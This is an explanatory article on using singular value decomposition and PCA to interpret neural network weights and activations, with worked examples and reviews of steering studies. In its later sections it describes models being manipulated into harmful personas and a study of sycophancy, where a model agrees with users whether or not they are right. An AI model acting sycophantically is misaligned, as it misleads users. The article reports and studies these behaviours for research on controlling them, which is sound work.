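# Singular value decomposition of neural network weights and activations: what each reveals

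## The algorithm and the two kinds of matrix

The singular value decomposition (SVD) expresses any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a non-negative strength. Engineers and statisticians use it to compress images, fit models to data and summarise large tables. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, apply it to matrices of a network's weights and to matrices of its activations.

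Most of the computation in a neural network layer is multiplication by a matrix of *weights*, numbers that change during training and stay fixed afterwards. Each layer also produces a list of numbers, its *activations*, which differ from one input to the next. Stacking the activations from many inputs gives another matrix. The same SVD routine accepts either matrix and returns output in the same format. Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, warns against inferring much from this similarity. The SVD is only a way of breaking up a matrix, rather like factoring a number, and a decomposition of weights has no inherent connection with a decomposition of activations. Weights describe how a layer would transform any input, including inputs that never reach it, whereas activations describe how the network's internal states varied over the particular inputs collected.

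### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each one into a vector. Interpretability researchers take much of their vocabulary for what happens next from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Its central object is the *residual stream*, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and writes to. A layer reads by multiplying the stream by one matrix, and writes by multiplying the result by another and adding it to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the token's first vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Its individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's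 outputs unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions instead of meaningful coordinates.

An *attention head* moves information between tokens. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at token $j$, as a column vector. The head's output at token $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V .$$

Softmax turns the scores $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, into the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. The *QK matrix* $W_{QK}$ determines how strongly one token attends to another, and the *OV matrix* $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from an attended token. Both matrices are as wide as the residual stream, but their rank is at most the head's dimension, which is much smaller. The toy models in the 2021 paper typically had 12 heads of 64 dimensions each and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. An OV matrix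 of that size has 589,824 entries but at most 64 non-zero singular values.

The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron or *MLP*, works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result (a *neuron*), and multiplies by an output matrix. An MLP usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Because the nonlinear function comes between the two matrices, they can't be multiplied into one, unlike the two that form the OV matrix, so researchers decompose them separately.

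The model's *output matrix*, also called the unembedding, turns the final residual stream into one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying any other vector of the same length by this matrix shows which tokens that direction promotes or suppresses, a method called *vocabulary projection*. Researchers first applied it to the residual stream halfway through the model, a technique known as the logit lens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction if no later layer added anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same projection for the output of a single layer, and *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applies it to the singular vectors of OV matrices to label each direction with a list of tokens.

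Such a label describes only the direct route to the output. Later layers also read the stream, and a direction may do most of its work through them. There is some sign that this matters: the tuned lens, a refinement that learns a correction before projecting, gives better-calibrated predictions for the middle layers, according to *What do your logits know?*

### A sum of rank-one pieces

Let $W$ be a matrix that turns an input vector $x$ into an output $y = Wx$. Its SVD is

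$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

The $v_i$ are unit vectors in the input space, all at right angles to one another, and the $u_i$ are the same in the output space. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are positive and run from largest to smallest; the full list is the *spectrum*. The number of terms, $r$, is the rank of the matrix. Each term on its own has rank one, meaning that it responds to a single input direction and produces a single output direction. Multiplying by $x$ shows what the sum does:

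$$Wx = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, (v_i \cdot x)\, u_i .$$

Multiplying an input by $W$ measures how much of each $v_i$ the input contains, scales that amount by $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of the corresponding $u_i$ to the output. When $W$ is a weight matrix, $v_i$ is a *read direction* and $u_i$ its *write direction*.

*Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, an explanatory post for interpretability researchers, builds the SVD of $W$ one direction at a time. The first, $v_1$, is the unit vector that $W$ stretches the most. The length of $Wv_1$ is $\sigma_1$ and its direction is $u_1$. Next comes $v_2$, the most-stretched unit vector at right angles to $v_1$, and the process continues until $W$ sends every remaining vector to zero. The write directions $u_i$ must also be at right angles to each other. If $Wv_2$ had some component along $u_1$, tilting $v_1$ slightly towards or away from $v_2$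 would give a unit vector that $W$ stretches more than $v_1$, which contradicts the choice of $v_1$.

The post also compares the pieces with the neurons of an MLP, each of which has its own input and output direction. Unlike the pieces, neurons apply a nonlinear function. They also outnumber the dimensions of their input, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal to each other the way singular directions are.

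*Truncation* means keeping only some of the terms, usually the first $k$. The Eckart–Young theorem states that keeping the first $k$ terms gives the best approximation to $W$ among all matrices of rank $k$ or less, in both the Frobenius norm and the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the squared error of the truncated matrix $W_k$ in this norm is the sum of the discarded $\sigma_i^2$. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any unit vector, and the error in this norm is $\sigma_{k+1}$.

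Neither norm depends on the data. Let $D = W - W_k$ be the part that truncation removes, and suppose the inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix $C$, which describes how their coordinates vary together. The average squared error in the layer's output is then $\operatorname{tr}(D\,C\,D^\top)$, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If $C$ is the identity matrix, so that the inputs vary equally in every direction, this error is the squared Frobenius norm of $D$, and the theorem gives the approximation that best preserves the layer's outputs. If the inputs vary more in some directions than others, the theorem no longer guarantees this, because truncation drops a direction with a small singular value even when nearly every input lies along it.

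### What the decomposition leaves open

The SVD of a matrix is not quite unique. Negating both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the product $u_i v_i^\top$ unchanged, so two programs can return opposite signs for the same matrix and both be right. Negating only one of the two vectors gives a different matrix. The sign matters when projecting a write direction onto the vocabulary, which gives one list of promoted tokens and one of suppressed tokens. The arbitrary sign of $u_i$ determines which list is which, so finding out which tokens a component promotes on a particular input also requires checking the sign of $v_i \cdot x$.

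Equal singular values cause a more serious ambiguity. Take a multiple of the 2×2 identity matrix, $cI$ with $c > 0$. One valid decomposition uses the coordinate axes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Another uses the diagonals:

$$\frac{c}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac{c}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}c&0\\0&c\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $cI$ stretches every direction by the same amount, so any pair of perpendicular unit vectors can serve as its singular vectors. The routine used to compute the SVD determines which pair is returned. Likewise, if two singular values of a larger matrix are equal, the matrix determines the plane their vectors span but not the directions within it. Exact ties are unusual in trained weights, but when two singular values are nearly equal, small changes to the matrix can rotate their vectors by a large angle.

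### Principal components as singular vectors

An *activation matrix* $X$ has one row per token or example and one column per coordinate of a chosen layer. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, for example, collected the inputs to each layer at every token position in passages from two text collections, WikiText and BookCorpus. Subtract from every column its mean, and call the centred matrix $\bar X$. With $n$ rows, the *activation covariance* is

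$$C = \frac{1}{n}\,\bar X^\top \bar X .$$

The diagonal of the covariance matrix $C$ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of largest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of $C$, the vectors that $C$ only rescales.

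The link with the SVD takes two lines. Write the centred matrix as $\bar X = \sum_i s_i\, p_i q_i^\top$, with fresh letters to keep it apart from the weights. Substitute this into the formula for $C$. The $p_i$ are at right angles to each other, so every cross term vanishes, and

$$C = \sum_i \frac{s_i^2}{n}\, q_i q_i^\top .$$

The principal components are therefore the $q_i$, and the variance along each is $s_i^2/n$, the corresponding eigenvalue of $C$. The partner vector $p_i$ has one entry per token, which gives that token's position along the component, up to scale.

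Feucht uses a made-up layer with two coordinates and 800 sampled points. The coordinates have variances of 0.95 and 3.43 and a covariance of −0.88. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are about 3.71 and 0.67, so the first component accounts for 85% of the variance. The singular values of the centred 800×2 matrix are about 54 and 23. Sampling four times as many points from the same source would roughly double them, although the layer would be unchanged. The singular values of an activation matrix therefore describe the layer only after they are adjusted for sample size.

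Some researchers run the SVD on $C$ instead of $\bar X$. They get the same directions, because $C$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, but their singular values are variances, while those of $\bar X$ are proportional to standard deviations. Some researchers don't centre the activations. The matrix $X^\top X/n$ equals $C + \mu\mu^\top$, where $\mu$ is the mean activation, so a large mean can dominate the leading direction even if the activations don't vary along it.

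### The two side by side

| | Weight matrix $W$ | Centred activation matrix $\bar X$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | Coordinates of the layer's output | Tokens or examples |
| Columns | Coordinates of the layer's input | Coordinates of the chosen layer |
| Singular vectors with one entry per column | Read directions | Principal components |
| Singular vectors with one entry per row | Write directions | Positions of the tokens along each component |
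| A large singular value | The layer strongly amplifies inputs along the read direction | The collected activations vary widely along the component |
| Data needed | None | A sample of inputs, and the result depends on which sample |

The weight column of the table assumes that inputs are column vectors and that the layer computes $Wx$. Many papers instead treat inputs as row vectors and write $xW$, which swaps the roles of the left and right singular vectors. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, use row vectors to decompose the attention heads of CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space. Their *left* singular vectors are therefore the read directions and their *right* ones the write directions. Staats and colleagues use column vectors, so their right singular vectors are on the input side. The order of the matrix products also changes.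 The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) writes the QK matrix as $W_Q W_K^\top$ and puts the value matrix first in the OV product, the reverse of the 2021 framework.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* writes the OV matrix as $W_O W_V$, factors it as $USV$, and projects the $V$ vectors onto the vocabulary to see what a head encodes. If that product is in column-vector order, as it appears to be, the $V$ vectors are read directions, and the tokens describe what the head picks up from an attended position, which may differ from what it writes. The letters $U$ and $V$ don't reliably show which vectors are read directions and which are write directions, so it is safer to check which side of the matrix the input multiplies.

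The QK matrix is a special case because both of its sides take inputs. In the notation of *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), one side multiplies the destination token, which does the attending, and the other multiplies the source token. A singular pair of a QK matrix is therefore one direction to look for in the destination token and one to look for in the source token, and neither is an output direction.

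Researchers disagree somewhat on how much the last row of the table should count. Gentile and colleagues see not needing data as a main attraction of working with weights. TextSpan, an earlier method, described CLIP's heads from their activations on a large image collection such as ImageNet, and they argue that any bias in the images carries over into the description. This is a fair complaint, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the effect of a write direction also depends on the attention scores and on how well the input tokens align with its read direction. Weights can therefore show what a head is able to write, but how often and how strongly it writes each item depends on the inputs.

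### One layer, two rankings

A layer with three coordinates is enough to make the two decompositions disagree. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}10&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix},$$

or $\mathrm{diag}(10, 1, 3)$ for short. The layer multiplies the first coordinate of its input by 10, leaves the second alone and triples the third. Suppose that the inputs it receives have mean zero, that their coordinates are uncorrelated, and that the standard deviations are 0.1, 5 and 4.

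$W$ is diagonal, so its SVD needs no computation. Each read direction is a coordinate axis, and its write direction is the same axis. The singular values are 10, 3 and 1, for the first, third and second coordinates respectively. Truncating to one component keeps the first coordinate and preserves 100 of the 110 units of squared Frobenius norm, or 91%.

PCA on the inputs starts from the covariance $\mathrm{diag}(0.01, 25, 16)$. Its components are again the coordinate axes, in the order second, third, first. The second coordinate accounts for 61% of the variance and the first for about 0.02%, so the direction with the largest singular value in the weights has the smallest variance in the inputs. With ten thousand tokens, the singular values of the activation matrix would be about 500, 400 and 10. The 10 belongs to the first coordinate, whose singular value in the weight matrix is also 10, but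 the match is a coincidence.

| Coordinate | Singular value of $W$ | Rank by weights | Standard deviation of inputs | Rank by PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Both rankings are correct, but they have different uses. When the layer's inputs can be chosen freely, the ranking from the weights shows where a change of fixed size will alter the output most. A change of 0.1 in the first coordinate moves the output as far as a change of 1 in the second. PCA is the better guide for summarising the layer's actual inputs with a single number, and it selects the second coordinate. Neither ranking puts the third coordinate first, although it contributes most to the variance of the layer's output.

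Both rankings also depend on the units of the input space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that applying an invertible linear transformation to a model's word embeddings, and its inverse to the weights that follow, produces an identical model. If we multiply the first coordinate in the example by 100 before it reaches the layer and divide the first weight by 100, the layer becomes $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 1, 3)$ and the standard deviations become 10, 5 and 4, but the outputs don't change. The weight SVD now ranks the first coordinate last, and PCA ranks it first. Rotations don't change the rankings in this way, because they preserve lengths. Real transformers allow this kind of rescaling because layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters a layer, often includes an adjustable multiplier for each coordinate. Gentile and colleagues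 remove that particular freedom by folding the multipliers into the neighbouring weights before any decomposition.

### Features and superposition

Researchers usually hope that either decomposition will reveal *features*, which are properties of the input that the model represents and uses, such as the colour red in an image or the language of a text. The word is hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but this is too broad because it would include "cat plus car". They also considered counting any property that humans understand, but this would exclude properties that a model represents but people don't yet understand. They tentatively settled on a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron.

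The definition comes with the hypothesis that features correspond to directions in activation space. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and is present to degree $a_i$, the activation vector is the sum of the $a_i w_i$. The directions need not be perpendicular, and there may be too many of them for that. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. *Superposition* is the representation of more features than a space has dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature makes several others appear weakly active. This does little harm if each feature is seldom active, since overlapping features then rarely occur together and the nonlinear parts of the network can filter out the weak signals.

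The 2022 paper demonstrated this in networks small enough to draw. One was trained to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them through a nonlinear function. When the features were almost always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, which is roughly what PCA would do. At 80% sparsity, with each feature absent four times in five, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The authors say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features and describes the transition by comparing the number of represented features with the width of the space. The features can all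 be perpendicular until their number exceeds the width, after which they have to overlap, at first with some features still left out.

If the pentagon's five feature directions, each of length one and 72 degrees from the next, are the columns of a 2×5 matrix, both of its singular values equal $\sqrt{2.5}$, about 1.58. As with the identity matrix, this tie means that any two perpendicular directions in the plane are valid singular vectors. PCA has the same problem if the five features vary independently and by the same amount, because the activation covariance is then a multiple of the identity. Both methods find the plane in which the features lie, but neither can identify any of the five directions.

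The pentagon is an example of a more general pattern. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that in such toy models, if the features use up all the capacity of the weight matrix, they fall into separate subspaces and form a tight frame within each one. A tight frame is a balanced arrangement in which, as in the pentagon, no direction gets more total weight than another. An SVD of the weights could tell apart subspaces whose singular values differ, but within each subspace it would return an arbitrary set of axes.

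*Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* takes the opposite view of orthogonality, and gives the independence of singular directions as a reason to expect them to be interpretable. The two views are compatible if a matrix acts on only a few strong features that barely overlap, as a 64-dimensional attention head might. Whether real heads are like this has to be tested empirically.

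## Decomposing activations: how it is done and used

In 1991, decades before the transformer, Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to follow how they changed as the network processed a sentence word by word. Barez, Wu and colleagues describe this work in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The calculation has hardly changed, but researchers now have far more activations to choose from, and the result depends heavily on which ones they put in the matrix.

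### From a model to a list of components

The researcher first chooses where in the network to take the activations, then which tokens to use, and finally which data set. Most studies use the residual stream after a particular layer, but the output of one attention head or the neurons of one MLP would also work. A long answer can supply several hundred rows, one per token, or a single row if the researcher averages over the answer or keeps only one position. Averaging suits properties that persist throughout the answer, such as tone, while a single position suits a decision that the model makes at a known point, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

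The researcher then runs the model, stores the chosen vectors as rows, subtracts the mean of each column and computes the SVD. After centring, $n$ rows have at most $n-1$ components with nonzero variance, however wide the layer is. Two hundred examples from a layer with 4,000 coordinates therefore give no information about variation in at least 3,801 dimensions.

SVD gives directions without labels. One way to label a direction is to sort the examples by their position along it and read those at both ends, although a pattern that is obvious at the extremes may not hold in between. Another is vocabulary projection, which shows only the direction's direct effect on the model's output.

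### Three kinds of row

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model represents politeness, and the model's activations have three coordinates. The first tracks the topic of the prompt and has a variance of 9. The second tracks politeness, averaging +1 for polite prompts and −1 for rude ones, with a variance of 0.25 within each group. The third tracks length and has a variance of 1. The coordinates vary independently, and half the prompts are polite.

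PCA on the activations from all the prompts puts topic first, because topic varies most. General text usually gives this kind of result, since the leading components describe whatever varies most across the collection. That may be a few outlier coordinates, and it may not be anything the researcher cares about.

PCA of *class means* starts by averaging all the polite prompts into one row and all the rude ones into another. The effect follows from a standard identity. If class $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the rows and has mean $m_k$ and covariance $C_k$, and $m$ is the overall mean, then

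$$C = \sum_k \pi_k C_k + \sum_k \pi_k (m_k - m)(m_k - m)^\top .$$

The first sum is the variation within classes, and the second is the variation between them. Averaging discards the first sum, which includes the variation in topic and length, so politeness is the only direction left.

In the third approach, each polite prompt has a rude partner on the same topic, and the rows are the differences between partners. Topic cancels exactly, politeness differs by 2 on average, and length differs at random. Without centring, the mean square is $2^2 + 0.5 = 4.5$ for politeness and 2 for length, so politeness comes first. Centring subtracts the average difference, which is the politeness contrast itself. This leaves 0.5 for politeness and 2 for length, so length comes first.

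| Rows of the matrix | Topic | Politeness | Length | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, centred | 9 | 1.25 | 1 | Topic |
| Class means, centred | 0 | 1 | 0 | Politeness |
| Paired differences, not centred | 0 | 4.5 | 2 | Politeness |
| Paired differences, centred | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | Length |

The uncentred version finds what the pairs have in common, while the centred version finds how the contrast varies across pairs. The centred version can be useful if the behaviour has several forms, but it may also pick up incidental differences between the prompts.

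### Explained variance and effective dimension

Let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ be the variances along the components. The share of variance that component $i$ explains is $\lambda_i$ divided by their sum, and papers often report how many components are needed to reach some threshold, such as 70% or 90%. An alternative that needs no threshold is the *participation ratio*, a common measure of effective dimension:

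$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} .$$

If $k$ components have equal variance and the rest have none, $D$ equals $k$, and if those $k$ variances are unequal, $D$ is lower. The three-coordinate layer discussed earlier had input variances of 25, 16 and 0.01, which gives $D = 41.01^2/881 \approx 1.9$, so its inputs are close to two-dimensional.

The two measures can differ widely when the variances have a long tail. If one component has a variance of 50 and fifty others have a variance of 1 each, reaching 70% of the total variance of 100 takes 21 components, and reaching 90% takes 41. The participation ratio is only $100^2/(2500+50) \approx 3.9$, because squaring the variances gives the largest one most of the weight. A paper that calls a set of activations "low-dimensional" therefore needs to state which measure it uses. Neither measure counts features. For example,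 when a toy model arranges five features as a pentagon, its activations have an effective dimension of 2 if the features vary independently and equally.

### SVCCA: comparing layers and networks

An early use of the SVD on the activations of deep networks was to measure how similar two layers are, rather than to interpret single directions. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), in 2017. It can compare layers of different widths or from different networks. The method runs the same inputs through both layers, applies the SVD to each activation matrix, and keeps enough components to explain, say, 99% of the variance. It then applies canonical correlation analysis, which finds one direction in each layer such that the positions of the inputs along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible, then a second pair uncorrelated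 with the first, and so on. The similarity score is the average of these correlations.

Canonical correlation ignores variance, so a direction along which the activations barely vary counts as much as the leading component. The SVD step truncates these low-variance directions because their noise could otherwise heavily affect the score. Raghu and colleagues compared each layer during training with its own final state and found that layers near the input settled first. They proposed freezing those layers early to save computation.

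SVCCA is now mainly of historical interest because later work found its score unreliable. In 2018, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio objected that a plain average gives every retained direction the same weight, and proposed a weighted average instead. Kornblith and colleagues showed in 2019 that a measure that doesn't change under any invertible linear transformation of a layer, such as canonical correlation, can't distinguish representations once they have at least as many dimensions as there are examples. They also tested whether similarity measures could match corresponding layers across networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Measures based on canonical correlation, including SVCCA, usually failed, whereas centred kernel alignment, which gives high-variance components more weight, matched the layers almost perfectly.

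### The Assistant Axis

More recently, researchers have used PCA to look for directions that control behaviour. *Steering* means changing a model's activations along a chosen direction while it generates text, usually by adding a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used PCA of class means to map the characters that a chat model can play, working with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

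The researchers used another language model to help draw up 275 roles, ranging from *gamer* to *oracle* and *hive*, with five instructions for eliciting each role. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge model marked whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the middle-layer residual stream over all response tokens, separately for the full and partial performances of each role. This gave between 377 and 463 rows for each model.

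Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance, depending on the model. The first component had roles such as *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant* at one end and *bard*, *ghost* and *leviathan* at the other. It was nearly the same in all three models, and the roles' positions along it had correlations above 0.92 between models. Later components were less similar. Qwen and Llama had similar second components (0.89), but Gemma's was different, and its third component was almost unrelated to theirs.

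Lu and colleagues suspected that the first component measured distance from the model's default persona, the helpful Assistant. To check, they projected the model's average activation when it answered without a role onto each of the top ten components. On the first component, this average lay 3% of the way in from the nearer edge of the range that the roles covered. On the other nine, it lay between 27% and 50% of the way in.

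The 70% refers to variance *between roles*. The same components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in 18,777 ordinary chat responses, and the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses. The result also depends on the list of roles. With fewer roles like ghost and leviathan, there would be less variance along the first component, and a different contrast might have been the first component instead.

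The base version of Gemma, before any training as an assistant, gave nearly identical components. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model acquires these axes in pre-training. That seems plausible, but the base model processed responses written by the chat version, so some of the match could come from the shared text.

For steering, the researchers used the Assistant Axis rather than the first component. They defined this axis as the average default activation minus the average of the fully role-playing vectors. PCA had suggested this contrast, and the difference of means is a simpler way to measure it. At the middle layer, the axis and the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 in every model. The two worked equally well, but the researchers recommend the difference of means because nothing guarantees that the first component of another model will be an Assistant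 direction.

Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was asked where it came from while playing an economist, it began to claim it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began writing mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant made the models harder to manipulate with prompts that assign them a harmful persona. It significantly reduced the success rate of these prompts, which was between 65.3% and 88.5% without steering.

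The researchers also tried a gentler intervention, *activation capping*, which leaves an activation $h$ alone unless its component along the axis $v$ falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0) .$$

The method cut harmful responses by nearly 60% when applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with no overall loss on four capability tests. These settings came from a sweep over the same tests, so the figure is probably a little too high.

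### Sycophancy and paired differences

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (August 2026), Chen, Feng and colleagues tried to increase or decrease it with a single control. They built 200 pairs of prompts from multiple-choice questions. One example asks what causes the seasons. In the sycophantic prompt, option A is the distance between the Earth and the Sun, and the user says they think the answer is A. In the honest prompt, option A is the tilt of the Earth's axis, and the user says they think the answer is B. Both prompts end with "Answer: (A)", so the final tokens are identical.

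This design is careful, but the prompts in a pair still differ in the order of the options, the letter the user names, and whether the given answer is correct. The differences between their activations could reflect any of these.

For each pair, the researchers subtracted the honest activation from the sycophantic one, using the residual stream at one layer and at the token just before the closing bracket. They centred the 200 differences, applied the SVD and kept the leading $K$ directions. As in the politeness example, centring removes the average difference, which a standard method, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), uses for steering. The retained directions therefore describe how the pairs vary around the average contrast. $K$ was more than half of the maximum of 199, at 100 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 150 for Gemma 2 9B.

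To choose the layer and $K$, Chen and colleagues measured the share of each activation's squared length in the retained subspace, and how well this share separated honest from sycophantic prompts. They scored the separation by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random honest prompt has a larger share than a random sycophantic one, so 0.5 is chance. For Qwen, the AUROC was 0.94 at layer 25 and 0.57 at layer 27. They computed these scores on the same pairs that defined the subspace, so the scores don't show whether the separation holds on new prompts.

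The dial is a number $\beta$. If the rows of $P$ are the retained directions and $\mu$ is the average difference, the steered activation is

$$\tilde h = \mu + \beta^2 P^\top P\,(h-\mu) + \beta\,(I - P^\top P)(h-\mu) .$$

The formula multiplies the part of the activation inside the subspace by $\beta^2$ and the rest by $\beta$, so $\beta = 1$ changes nothing. Reversing the sign of any direction leaves $P^\top P$ unchanged, so the formula doesn't determine which end of a direction is honest. Chen and colleagues found by experiment that values of $\beta$ above 1 tended to make answers more honest and values below 1 more sycophantic, but they don't claim to explain why.

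Over nine combinations of model and data set, the best settings raised the share of honest answers by an average of 13.5 percentage points or lowered it by 18.0, compared with 8.2 and 15.5 for CAA. The main advantage was predictability. The rank correlation between $\beta$ and honesty averaged +0.92, but only −0.12 for CAA, where stronger steering often had the wrong effect. The pattern mostly held for free-form answers, though with only 30 examples per setting.

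It is harder to say how much of this is due to PCA. The correlation dropped to +0.18 at a different layer, to +0.09 with a different $K$, and to between −0.03 and +0.48 with other exponents. This suggests that the smooth control depends on a well-tuned combination of settings. The ablations also don't include a random subspace of the same size, which would have shown whether these particular directions matter.

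Chen and colleagues projected the top ten components onto the vocabulary. One side of the components promoted analytical words such as "reasoning", "formally" and "false". The other side promoted words of agreement ("indeed", "truly", "sure") along with fragments of programming code, such as "MockMvc", that have no apparent connection to sycophancy. They conclude that the subspace contains noise as well as signal, and suggest that this helps explain why their method also has to rescale the rest of the activation. A subspace can therefore be useful for control even if not every direction in it is a clean feature.

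Both studies used steering to test whether the direction affects the model's behavior, which PCA can't show. PCA shows that a collection of activations varies along a direction, but the result would be the same if every later layer ignored that direction. A successful steering test shows that changing the activations along the direction changes what the model does, at least at the strengths and on the prompts the researchers tried. It doesn't show that the model relies on the direction when nobody intervenes, and an intervention can have the expected effect through a different mechanism than the researchers assumed.

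### PCA as a baseline: AxBench

PCA is also a low-compute baseline for newer ways of finding features. The main alternative is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these and other methods on 500 concepts, in two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For every concept, they generated 72 texts that express it and 72 that don't. They tested each method's direction for a concept on detecting the concept in new texts and on steering the model to bring it into its answers.

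| Method | Detection (AUROC; chance is 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

PCA did poorly on both tests, largely because of how Wu and colleagues set it up. They took the activations of every token in the texts that express the concept, subtracted their mean, and used the first component. These texts differ from the others mostly in their mean activation, which centring removes. The first component then captures the largest source of variation *among* texts that already share the concept, such as their topic or syntax. Wu and colleagues add in a footnote that using all the texts made no significant difference. This isn't surprising, because with two equally sized classes whose means lie a distance $\delta$ apart, the gap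 between them contributes only $\delta^2/4$ to the variance. If the leading variance within the classes is 9 and the variance along the concept direction is 1, the concept direction becomes the first component only when $\delta$ exceeds about 5.7.

The arbitrary sign of a principal component may also have made PCA worse at detection, since a component that points the wrong way gives lower scores to texts with the concept. Given these disadvantages, Wu and colleagues call PCA's better-than-chance detection impressive for a method that finds its direction without labels.

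A direction that reliably identifies a concept may be a poor one for steering. The linear probe, a classifier trained on the activations, detected concepts almost as well as the difference in means but steered slightly worse than PCA.

The ranking also depends on how each method selects its direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders came close to a fine-tuning method on AxBench once a supervised procedure chose and labelled their features. They didn't test PCA, but the same doubt applies to it, because AxBench used the first component and a later one might have matched the concept better.

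### PCA on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use labelled data to choose the components. They start from a hypothesis about a variable that the model computes on the way to its answer, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. They run the model on one question, replace part of its activation with the corresponding part from a second question, and check whether the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts. The score is the percentage of swaps that change the answer as predicted.

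For PCA, Mueller and colleagues train a mask, a yes-or-no choice for each component, to select the components whose swapping gives the highest score. They learn the same kind of mask over the layer's ordinary coordinates to test whether PCA's axes are any better. They also compare these methods with a full-vector baseline, which swaps everything, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the labels to learn the directions themselves.

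| Task and variable (model) | DAS | Mask on PCA | Mask on ordinary coordinates | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, answer (Gemma 2 2B) | 88 | 78 | 82 | 63 |
| Science questions, position (Llama 3.1 8B) | 74 | 72 | 69 | 47 |
| Cities, continent (Gemma 2 2B) | 75 | 63 | 66 | 48 |
| Addition, carried digit (Llama 3.1 8B) | 54 | 37 | 47 | 35 |
| Simple multiple choice, answer (Gemma 2 2B) | 95 | 57 | 84 | 61 |
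| Simple multiple choice, answer (Qwen 2.5 0.5B) | 86 | 22 | 46 | 35 |

These are averages over layers. On the grade-school science questions, PCA does slightly worse than the ordinary coordinates for the answer and slightly better for the position, in both Gemma and Llama. The two also perform about equally on a task that involves identifying the indirect object of a sentence. The score there is an error, so lower is better, and PCA scored 2.33 against 2.35 for the ordinary coordinates on one variable and 2.24 against 2.22 on the other. PCA does better on these tasks than on AxBench largely because the order of its components no longer matters. The mask can skip the leading components and combine several later ones, so the concept only has to be separable along PCA's axes. The prompts in each task are also very uniform, which probably leaves fewer unrelated sources of variation to compete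 with the variable.

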